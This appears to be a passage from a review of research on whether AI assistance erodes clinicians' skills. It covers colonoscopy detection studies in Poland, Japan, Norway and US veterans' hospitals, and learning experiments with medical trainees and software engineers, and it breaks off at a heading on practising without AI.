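Germany's breast screening alert raised the worry that radiologists search less carefully when they know software will catch their mistakes. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this with 52 people who had no expertise in reading mammograms. The participants searched 100 artificial images for clusters of tiny specks like the calcium deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer. In one condition they searched alone, and in the other they searched first and then looked again with the software's marks.

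When participants knew that the software would mark the image after their first search, they looked at less of the image during that search. But they did not find significantly fewer of the clusters that the software had failed to mark, perhaps because the second look made up for the less thorough first one.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), untrained participants missed fewer cancers when the computer's marks appeared after their own search than when the marks were there from the start. This supports showing marks late. It also seems to be evidence against a safety-net effect, in which people search less thoroughly because they expect marks, but it doesn't rule one out. Participants in both conditions knew they would get marks, and they might have searched more thoroughly with none to come.

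A clinician may work less carefully when she believes the software will catch her mistakes. If she knows it is off today, she has every reason to search properly, so a fall in performance on days without AI needs another explanation, such as a habit of searching quickly or a loss of ability.

### Fewer errors to learn from

A radiologist who reads a scan alone and later learns that she missed a tumour can look at the scan again and learn what to watch for. If software marks the tumour before she has made up her mind, she never finds out whether she would have missed it. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026), a philosophical paper on medical expertise, includes this lack of correction among the accounts of how automation weakens clinical skills.

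If the software were removed, the radiologist would make her own errors again, but she would often not learn from them because nobody would tell her about them. Software could improve her skill if it showed its marks only after she had recorded her own findings, because every disagreement would point to a possible mistake. The timing of the marks may therefore determine whether she learns more or less than she would without the software.

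### The comparison that defines a loss

To measure skill loss, researchers need to estimate

effect of exposure = unassisted performance after exposure − unassisted performance at the same time without exposure

The effect on skill is how well clinicians perform unassisted after using the system, minus how well they would have performed unassisted had they never used it. A negative result means that the system has made them worse at working without it. Nobody can observe both quantities for the same person, so every study has to find a substitute for the second.

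In colonoscopy, the usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Suppose a hospital's ADR is 28% before it introduces AI, and a year later its doctors reach 25% when they work without it. At a similar hospital that never used AI, the rate falls from 28% to 26% over the same year, because both hospitals have begun to see younger patients. The change in patients therefore accounts for two of the three points lost at the first hospital, and the estimated effect of AI is −1 percentage point.

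A hospital can also lose skill without its unassisted rate falling. If its rate had stayed at 28% while better cameras raised the other hospital's rate to 30%, it would have lost two points relative to the other hospital.

### What can mislead each design

A before-and-after study compares clinicians' performance with their own earlier performance. This removes stable differences between people, but any other change over the period, particularly in which patients are examined without AI, can be mistaken for an effect of AI. If staff turn the software on for high-risk patients, the patients examined without it will have fewer adenomas, and the doctors will seem to have got worse.

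A study with parallel groups compares clinicians who use the system with clinicians who don't over the same period. Hospitals that buy AI early may differ from the rest in staff, equipment and patients. Researchers can address this by randomly assigning hospitals or clinicians to use the system, provided the comparison group doesn't actually use it. Such a comparison group would be hard to arrange for LLMs because so many clinicians already use them.

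In a removal study, researchers measure clinicians' performance after an AI system is withdrawn. A drop on the first day doesn't prove that clinicians have lost skill, because they have also lost the system's help. If doctors had an adenoma detection rate of 28% before AI and 34% with it, only a rate below 28% after withdrawal would suggest a loss of skill. Recovery within days suggests that the clinicians had been making less effort, while a slow recovery suggests that they are relearning the skill. But clinicians who know the system is gone may be unusually careful for a while, which would hide a loss of skill.

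Randomized crossovers have each participant work both with and without the system, with chance deciding which comes first. Troya and colleagues used a crossover design with a three-week break. It works well for effects that stop when the system does, but it can conceal a lasting loss. Suppose that doctors have an ADR of 28% without AI and 34% with it, and that using AI in the first period costs them three points of unassisted skill in the second:

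| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 34% with AI | 25% without AI |
| AI second | 28% without AI | 34% with AI |

The average is 34% with AI and 26.5% without it. AI seems to add 7.5 points instead of the true six because the damage to the doctors' skill lowers the unassisted average. To find the loss, researchers would have to compare the two unassisted rates, 25% and 28%, which come from different people at different times.

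### How many procedures a study needs

Small losses are hard to detect. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance (a power of 80%) of detecting a fall in ADR from 28% to 25%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of colonoscopies they need in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.28 − 0.25)² ≈ 3,400

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A unit that does 100 colonoscopies a week would need 34 weeks of data from before the AI arrives, and another 34 weeks of unassisted work after its doctors have got used to the AI. Detecting a six-point fall, from 28% to 22%, would take about 800 procedures per period, while detecting a one-point fall would take about 31,000.

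The formula treats every colonoscopy as independent, but results cluster by clinician. Suppose 20 doctors each do 170 colonoscopies per period, for a total of 3,400. If AI affects some doctors more than others, so that their true changes have a standard deviation of five points around the average fall of three, the power drops from 80% to about 50%. Even an unlimited number of colonoscopies by the same 20 doctors would leave it just under 80%. To reach 80%, the study would need about 42 doctors and 7,100 colonoscopies per period. A study comparing two separate groups of doctors would need even more, because doctors' usual detection rates also differ.

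Researchers could reduce these numbers by testing every doctor on the same recordings, chosen so that the researchers already know where the polyps are. Differences between patients would no longer matter, and no patient would have to go without the software. But watching a recording doesn't test how well a doctor steers the camera, and people who know they are taking a test usually try hard.

Because doctors make an extra effort on the recordings, their scores are useful alongside figures from the clinic. If a doctor's unassisted detection rate in the clinic and her score on the recordings both fall, she has probably lost some ability to recognise polyps and needs practice. If only her clinic rate falls, she can still recognise polyps when she concentrates, and her hospital should check how quickly she works and how well she handles the camera before sending her for retraining in spotting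 polyps.

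## Evidence on skill from colonoscopy

Sánchez reviewed research on AI and diagnostic reasoning and found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study. Teams in Japan and Norway have also measured how well doctors find bowel growths without AI after working with it, and neither team saw a clear decline.

### The examination and what the detection rate measures

In a colonoscopy, the doctor pushes a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back over roughly ten minutes, inspecting the wall and removing the growths she finds. A laboratory determines which of them were adenomas. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software usually runs while she withdraws the camera. Each time it draws a box, sometimes with a sound, she has to decide whether the box marks a growth or only a fold or some stool. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues,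 2026) cites counts of 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, though most vanish quickly.

Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate (ADR) because patients whose doctors have a higher rate are less likely to develop or die of colorectal cancer after the examination. The ADR is a crude measure. It counts only whether a doctor found at least one adenoma in each patient, so five adenomas count the same as one, and a 3 mm adenoma counts the same as a 3 cm one.

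Henry and East (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the ADR probably predicts cancer because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel. CADe can raise the ADR by pointing out tiny adenomas already in view, without making the inspection more careful, so an increase in ADR with CADe may prevent fewer cancers than the same increase would have before CADe. When the software is off, the ADR still depends on the doctor's own inspection, so it is a reasonable measure of unassisted performance.

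Computer-aided detection (CADe) raises the adenoma detection rate in most trials. An analysis of 44 randomized trials with more than 36,000 patients found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with CADe and 36.7% without it (Zhou, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The American Gastroenterological Association nevertheless made no recommendation for or against CADe in 2025, because the evidence on cancer was too uncertain. In a newer analysis of US health records, the rate of interval cancers with AI-assisted colonoscopy was nearly half the earlier rate (GI & Hepatology News, *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection*, 2026), though other improvements in colonoscopy may account for part of the difference.

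### A six-point fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced CADe in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the examination date determined whether the doctor used CADe. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced CADe with unassisted colonoscopies from the three months after.

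The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* also gives the result for the colonoscopies they did with the software on:

| | Before, AI off | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 | 186 |
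| ADR | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI assistance fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), equivalent to 60 fewer patients per 1,000 colonoscopies. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high after the introduction of AI as before (0.53 to 0.89).

The recorded changes in patients between the two periods, which critics have pointed to, don't explain the fall in the adenoma detection rate (ADR). Zhou reports that 62% of patients were women before AI and 55% afterwards. Men have more adenomas, so this change should have raised the ADR slightly. The unadjusted odds ratio is 0.73, and adjustment moves it further from 1, so if anything the known differences in patients hid part of the fall.

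Unrecorded differences between the patient groups are harder to rule out. Zhou notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether patients were randomly assigned to unassisted colonoscopy after AI was introduced, so staff may sometimes have kept the software on for patients they thought were at higher risk.

The centres also became busier. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths. Another commentator, Allan Tucker, mentions major changes to the endoscopy department midway through the study. The researchers did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which would have shown whether they had started to hurry.

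Osmani also doubts that a doctor with almost three decades of experience could lose real skill in three months. The doctors' limited exposure to AI supports his doubt. The 734 assisted colonoscopies come to about 39 per doctor, and doctors must have done many of the unassisted ones before reaching that total. A doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like after a few dozen AI-assisted ones, but she could start to search less carefully within days.

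It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. Advanced adenomas, which are large or look more abnormal under the microscope, are more likely to become cancer. Doctors found 0.062 of these per colonoscopy before AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards. They found six cancers before and eight after. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but the confidence interval for advanced adenomas includes changes of about 0.03 in either direction, roughly half the original rate.

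### The low rate with the software on

In the Polish data, the ADR with AI on was 25.3%, 3.1 points below the rate before AI. That difference could be due to chance, since the published counts give an interval from a fall of 7.5 points to a rise of 1.4. But the result is still puzzling, because the rate would have been about 36% if CADe had added the eight points seen in the earlier trials.

If doctors had struggled only when the software was off, that would not explain this result. Something else, such as the heavier workload, may have lowered detection in every colonoscopy, with AI making up about half of the loss. Or the doctors may have begun to search less carefully whether or not the software was on, and the software's boxes caught only some of what they missed. The Polish data can't distinguish between these explanations, but a comparison with similar hospitals that never introduced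 AI might have.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more optimistic reading in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggest doctors may reallocate their skill, spending less attention on watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall and judging which growths matter. That would be a good exchange if the software monitored the frames reliably. But if doctors were exposing the wall better, they should have found more adenomas with the software on, and they found fewer than before.

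Yuichi Mori, the Polish study's senior author, has suggested that the result casts doubt on earlier trials of CADe. If doctors in those trials had already become worse at unassisted colonoscopy, the comparison groups would have had unusually low detection rates, making AI look better than it was. In the Polish study, whether AI appears to help depends on the comparison. The detection rate with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than in unassisted colonoscopies in the same three months, but 3.1 points lower than in the months before AI was introduced. Zhou considers Mori's suggestion hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

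In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also suspect that the loss could be greater for sessile serrated lesions, growths that can turn into cancer but which the study's ADR didn't include. These look quite different from ordinary adenomas and take more mental effort to find.

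### Three years of alternating in Yokohama

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one hospital in Yokohama from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the same doctors worked with and without it. This arrangement resembles the Polish one but lasted three years.

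The researchers matched each patient examined with CADe to a similar patient examined without it, rather than randomizing patients. This left 2,356 patients in each group. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part, so each did an average of about 44 of the unassisted colonoscopies over the three years. That is too few to follow individuals closely, so Okumura and colleagues divided the doctors into high detectors, whose ADR before CADe was at least 25%, and low detectors.

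They tracked each group with a cumulative sum, a running score that shows whether results are better or worse than a reference rate. In a simple version with a reference of 25%, a colonoscopy in which the doctor finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the score, and one in which she finds none subtracts 0.25. After 40 colonoscopies, the score is 0 with ten successes, +2 with 12 and −2 with eight. A steady decline in skill would make a plot of the score curve downwards.

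In unassisted colonoscopies, the trend in detection did not turn downwards in either group. High detectors improved over time without CADe, while low detectors did not change significantly. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal".

The improvement among high detectors is more impressive than it looks. Some of them must have been classed as high detectors because of good luck in their earlier colonoscopies, so their results should have fallen towards the average even if their skill stayed the same. Low detectors should likewise have improved a little, so their unchanged results could reflect a small loss of skill.

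Doctors also gain experience over three years. Every doctor in the study had access to CADe, so nobody knows how much they would have improved without it. The study makes a fall as large as the Polish one look unlikely at this hospital, but it can't rule out that CADe slowed the doctors' learning.

### The dispute over missed cancers

Henry and East accept that Okumura and colleagues found no drop in ADR, but they point out that, in the published results, doctors working without CADe found more of the larger adenomas, more high-grade ones (the most abnormal under the microscope) and more cancers. They suggest that the boxes may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

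In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Yokohama team reports that high-grade adenomas made up 4.6% (79) without CADe and 3.0% (72) with it. Cancers made up 1.8% (31) without CADe and 0.7% (16) with it.

All four percentages fit if they are shares of the growths doctors found, which seem to have numbered roughly 1,700 without CADe and 2,300 or 2,400 with it. They can't be shares of patients, because 79 out of 2,356 is 3.4%, not 4.6%. This matters because software that finds hundreds of extra small growths will lower the share that are dangerous, even if doctors miss none of the dangerous ones.

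Similar shares of patients in the two groups had high-grade adenomas (3.4% and 3.1%), but the difference in cancers remained (1.3% and 0.7%). By a simple calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in 100. That is weak evidence of a real difference when researchers have compared several kinds of growth.

The cancers averaged about 2 cm in diameter. The Yokohama team argues that doctors rarely overlook growths of this size, with or without CADe, so the patients in the two groups probably differed in some way that the matching did not account for. This explanation is more plausible than doctors being so distracted that they missed half of all cancers. The team agrees with Henry and East, though, that nobody yet knows whether the higher ADR with AI prevents cancer.

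### Before, during and after CADe in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics who worked first without CADe software, then with it, then without it again. The endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Six were experienced and had already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. The other seven had done between 100 and 1,000 and were still learning.

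The researchers used the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than the ADR. Norway's quality register uses this measure because it doesn't require a laboratory result. The doctor estimates the size by comparing the polyp with an instrument such as the forceps.

| | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal | Odds ratio, after versus before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
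| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The experienced doctors' polyp detection did not measurably improve with CADe or decline after it was removed. The less experienced doctors' adjusted odds of finding a polyp were 1.43 times as high with CADe as before (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84).

The odds ratio of 1.03 indicates almost no lasting change among the less experienced doctors, although their final detection rate of 36.3% suggests that they, too, kept more than half of their gain. The group's average rose largely because the doctors who did most of the later colonoscopies had always found more polyps. Three of the seven doctors, who had been among the lowest detectors at the start, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies after the removal. If every doctor had kept exactly her original detection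 rate, the group's average would still have risen from 31.9% to 35.8%.

The odds ratio of 1.03 is adjusted for these differences between doctors, but not for the changes in their patients. After the removal, the less experienced doctors' patients had a median age of 61, up from 56, and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease, a condition in which the doctors found relatively few polyps. Both changes should have made polyps more common. Adjusting for them would probably lower the odds ratio, possibly to below 1.

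These doctors had also gained about 17 months of experience between their average first-phase and last-phase colonoscopy, and doctors at their stage might improve in that time anyway. The result could therefore mean that CADe had no lasting effect, or that ordinary learning made up for a modest loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues mention this effect of time as a reason for caution, but they are a little too confident when they write that their results argue against the idea that CADe erodes the skills of less experienced doctors.

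Other research on trainees does not settle how training with CADe affects later performance without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomized trials with 3,158 patients. It finds that CADe helps while it is on, and names performance without CADe after training as the priority for future research. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) did examine later independent work, and reports better quality measures after training with CADe. The study included only six endoscopists, so one or two naturally gifted doctors could have produced the difference.

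In the Norwegian study, Pedersen and colleagues label three of the six experienced doctors "deskilled" and three "upskilled", but the labels mean only that a doctor's detection rate fell or rose. Even the largest fall among the experienced doctors, from 36.1% to 28.5%, could be due to chance. One of the less experienced "deskilled" doctors found polyps in 3 of 17 colonoscopies at the end, and finding them in one more would have put the rate above its starting point.

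The score counts only adenomas judged to be at least 5 mm, so a doctor who began to miss only smaller ones would keep the same score. She could also raise her score without finding more polyps, by judging 4 mm polyps to be 5 mm. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that overestimating size may be one reason the less experienced doctors outscored the experienced ones in every phase.

### More adenomas at US veterans' hospitals

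In the largest study of CADe in ordinary practice, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) analysed more than 334,000 colonoscopies from the US Veterans Health Administration. Between October 2022 and February 2023, 42 randomly selected facilities received CADe devices and 97 others did not.

The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with CADe and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference of 4.9 percentage points between the two changes. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.22 times as high with CADe available (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28). The comparison facilities had not received the devices, so Mori's worry about spoiled comparison groups hardly applies here, and the benefit can't be merely an effect of doctors getting worse without AI.

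Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News, in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, that he had expected CADe to help weaker detectors most, but doctors improved by similar amounts whatever their starting level. Among doctors who began with a detection rate below 40%, 55% reached that level at facilities with CADe, as did 20% at comparison facilities. The second figure shows that some doctors can appear to improve without new equipment.

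A randomized trial of 1,373 patients, reported in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, did not find that CADe improved the ADR, which was 54.7% with CADe and 53.9% without it. Its doctors already had a high detection rate, but so did those in the veterans' study. The odds ratio was 1.04, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.30, so an effect as large as 1.22 remains possible. Doctors in this trial found more serrated lesions with CADe, but Dominitz and colleagues saw no such increase.

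The veterans' study provides little evidence about skill, because the researchers had no record of which colonoscopies doctors had done with CADe switched on. GI & Hepatology News reports that roughly three in four of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey used it for more than 80% of their screening and follow-up examinations. If doctors used it in exactly 80% of all colonoscopies, the overall ADR of 54.9% would be consistent with either a loss of skill or none. If their unassisted ADR fell by six points, as in Poland, from 50.7% to 44.7%, an assisted ADR of about 57.5% would produce the overall figure. If their unassisted ADR didn't fall, the assisted ADR would have to be about 56%.

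The researchers also had no data on polyp size or advanced growths, and computer-aided detection (CADe) did not significantly change how many cancers doctors found. Dominitz and colleagues state that the effects on cancer and on skill remain undetermined. Dominitz compares CADe to blind-spot indicators in cars, which might make drivers worse at driving without them but still prevent accidents. On that view, a loss of skill matters only to the extent that doctors will have to work without CADe.

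### Which explanations survive

| Study | Doctors and exposure to AI | Unassisted result | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19 experienced doctors, three months of alternating | ADR fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Workload and other changes may have lowered detection |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | 53 doctors, three years of alternating | No decline in ADR | Growing experience could hide a loss |
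| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 6 experienced doctors, tested after removal | From 28.3% to 27.2%, polyps of 5 mm or more | Misses losses that are brief or limited to tiny polyps |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 7 less experienced doctors, tested after removal | From 31.9% to 36.3%, same measure | Changes in patients, and ordinary learning |
| Dominitz and colleagues, US | 269 doctors with CADe, 547 without | Not measured | No record of when CADe was on |

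The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they appear to. The odds ratio was 0.69 in Poland and 0.93 for experienced doctors in Norway, but the confidence intervals overlap. If the true effect were the same in both countries, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, by a rough calculation. The Norwegian interval also includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

Pedersen and colleagues propose that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If doctors search less carefully while they are used to having help, they may recover soon after losing it. The experienced Norwegians' colonoscopies in the last phase took place, on average, about four months after those with CADe, which would leave time for a recovery. Pedersen and colleagues note that this explanation would fit the eye-tracking experiment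 by Troya and colleagues, in which people's eyes travelled less when boxes were on the screen.

The Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the idea that alternating between rooms with and without AI makes doctors careless in general. The Yokohama doctors also alternated, and for much longer, yet their unassisted detection didn't decline. Perhaps growing experience concealed the effect, or perhaps the effect depends on the hospital.

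The fall in Poland may also have been confined to small adenomas, which the Norwegian measure would have missed. That fits the unchanged rate of advanced adenomas there, and it would mean less harm to patients than a six-point fall suggests. But the Japanese adenoma detection rate included small adenomas, so this can't be the whole explanation either.

How much doctors rely on the software could matter more than how long they have had it. Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used CADe. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert, those in mid-career treated it as a safety net, and most of those late in their careers stopped using it because the false alarms distracted them. This pattern may explain why experienced Norwegian endoscopists neither gained nor lost anything. It doesn't fit the Polish result well, since doctors with 28 years' experience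 should have been among the least dependent on AI. However, the Polish trial required them to use it on certain days, so they may not have been free to stop.

A cause unrelated to skill, such as the rise in workload, fits the Polish evidence at least as well as deskilling does. It would explain both the rapid fall in ADR and the low ADR with the software on, and it could have been absent in Yokohama and Norway. Endoscopists may also have been temporarily less careful while AI was in regular use. A lasting loss of the ability to recognise adenomas is the least likely explanation for Poland, because the fall appeared within three months.

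None of the studies tests what happens after years of using AI in nearly every colonoscopy. The Polish and Japanese doctors kept in practice by doing about half of their colonoscopies without it, and the Norwegians used it continuously only for a limited period. Veterans' hospitals are moving towards much heavier use. Dominitz says the agency that runs them has decided to buy CADe devices for all of its roughly 155 endoscopy units, which will also leave no units without the devices for comparison.

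*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a large European trial that randomizes groups of patients or hospitals to measure the effect of CADe on colorectal cancer and deaths. If some of the trial's hospitals go without CADe for years, researchers may also be able to test for loss of skill by switching the software off at the others for a few weeks and comparing how many adenomas doctors find at each set of hospitals.

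## Trainees, and keeping skills in practice

The less experienced endoscopists in Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian study had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so the researchers could compare the endoscopists' results with CADe to their earlier results without it. A resident (a doctor training in a specialty) who works with software from her first week has no such earlier results. If she does badly when the software is off, she has to learn the task for the first time rather than recover a lost skill.

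### Skills that never form and skills learned wrong

Never-skilling is failing to learn a skill because a system did the work during training. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) consider it a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling.

When training with AI leaves learners less skilled than they would otherwise have become, the loss is easy to miss because learners nearly always improve. Suppose a resident who trains with AI reads 40% of a set of difficult X-rays correctly at the start of her training and 70% two years later, both times without AI. If she would have reached 80% by training without it, she is ten points worse off, even though she improved by 30. Only a comparison with similar residents who trained without AI could reveal the loss, and such residents are becoming hard to find. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and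 colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI.

Tsim and colleagues define mis-skilling as acquiring a flawed skill that looks like genuine learning. For example, if detection software often fails to mark flat growths, a trainee who learns from the areas it marks may come to see flat growths as normal bowel. A hospital that compared her findings with the software's wouldn't notice the error, because both would miss the same growths. Switching the software off wouldn't correct the error either, because someone would have to show her what she had been missing.

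There is little evidence of mis-skilling, in which trainees learn errors from AI. Tsim and colleagues describe an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than students who saw no explanation, and the misled students' confidence no longer reflected whether they were right. Showing that they had learned the errors would require testing them later on new cases without the explanations, and the summary of the experiment mentions no such test.

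### Medical novices who learned from AI

The largest experiments on medical learners favour AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized experiments with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital, all new to reading scans. The trainees heard a one-hour lecture, attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, and then judged whether each of 30 CT scans showed lung cancer or a harmless growth.

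One experiment randomly assigned participants to have AI in a workshop, while assessing 30 scans, in both or in neither. The AI outlined each growth, listed features such as its volume and gave a probability of cancer. Participants who never had AI were right 67.8% of the time. Those who had it only in the workshop, and assessed the scans without it, were right 71.0% of the time, a difference of 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3).

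In the other experiment, one group had AI help for the first 15 scans but not for the last 15. On those last 15, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for participants who never had AI. Help with the task left people better at doing it alone, which is the opposite of never-skilling.

He and colleagues suggest that participants learned because the scan stayed in view, which let them connect the AI's estimate with what they saw. Prizes for the best performers also gave them a reason to pay attention. Another likely reason is that the comparison group had little to learn from, since the published design mentions no feedback on the scans they judged alone. The other group got a second opinion on each scan from an AI that was right on 25 of the 30. The AI might add much less for a resident whose supervisor already corrects her. The experiments tested participants soon after they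 had used the AI, so the results can't show how long the benefit lasts.

In the four-group experiment, participants who had AI only while reading the scans found 71% of the cancers, compared with 79% for those who never had it. They were still more accurate overall because they raised far fewer false alarms.

He and colleagues also conclude that having AI in the workshop taught participants when to overrule it. Among those who had AI during the scans, having it in the workshop too lowered the rate of rejecting correct advice from 22.8% to 15.5%, but the rate of accepting wrong advice stayed at about a third. The conclusion rests on a second analysis, which counts the AI as diagnosing cancer only if it gave a probability of at least 95%. This raises the number of "wrong" AI answers from five to 13 by adding cancers to which the AI had given a probability between 50% and 95%. A participant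 who saw "80%" and answered "cancer" therefore counts as having overruled the AI.

### Residents and medical students

In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight Italian radiology residents scored 150 chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 for lung damage, from 0 to 18. They scored 50 alone, 50 with an AI's scores available at the click of a button, and 50 with them always on screen. When they had the button, they used it for 70% of the X-rays. Both kinds of help reduced their errors, and their agreement with one another was 22% higher with the scores always visible than without AI.

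Expert radiologists had agreed that an error of up to 2 points was acceptable. When the AI was off by 2 to 3 points, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with the AI's. When it was off by more than 3, the residents' errors stopped growing and averaged just under 3 points. Savardi and colleagues call this resilience. The residents stopped following the AI when it was badly wrong, but their average error was still above the acceptable limit.

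Oettl and colleagues cite the study by Savardi and colleagues as evidence that AI can "upskill" trainees. It shows that residents do better with AI than without it, but Savardi and colleagues didn't test whether the residents scored better alone afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of mammography residents, also leaves open whether repeated use would improve their independent reading or make them more dependent on AI.

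The trials that did test learners after training are small. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reviews one in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound scans. Those who trained with computer-aided diagnosis averaged 52 points, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, compares two trials with medical students. Training with AI made students better at spotting hip fractures after 100 practice cases, but it made no significant difference to their reading of chest X-rays after 15 cases. The chest software was also less accurate, because it had to detect many different findings.

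LLM tools can improve students' work without clearly helping them remember more. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, 44 second-year students prepared for class with and without a chatbot built around their course. Teachers rated the students' notes and group discussions higher when the students had used the chatbot, but there was no significant difference in how much they remembered on a later test.

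### A trial with 52 software engineers

The best-known experiment on learning with an LLM comes from programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write all the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

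The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group scored 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The AI group was not reliably faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. While programming, the engineers without AI had run into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong.

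| How engineers used the assistant | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
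| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Engineers who asked only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who already understood more may have preferred to ask about concepts. The 86% figure also comes from only two people.

How well the trial's results apply to medicine depends on the task. A resident who asks an LLM for a diagnosis and a treatment plan can copy the answer, much as an engineer pastes code. If she learns less as a result, she may also be worse at finding the LLM's mistakes. When the AI instead draws a box on an X-ray, she still has the X-ray in front of her, which is closer to the experiments by He and colleagues, where AI helped.

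The trial also lasted about an hour, and the engineers were told to work as fast as they could. More than half had at least seven years' experience, so they were learning a new tool rather than a profession. A residency lasts years, and residents have supervisors who question them and patients who come back. The result is a good reason to worry about residents who hand whole problems to an LLM, but the 17-point gap does not show how much skill they would lose.

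Other experiments have found both losses and gains in skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI assistance lowered later unassisted performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person down to the 34th percentile. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In another experiment, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unassisted test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked it to explain concepts.

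### Practising and testing without AI

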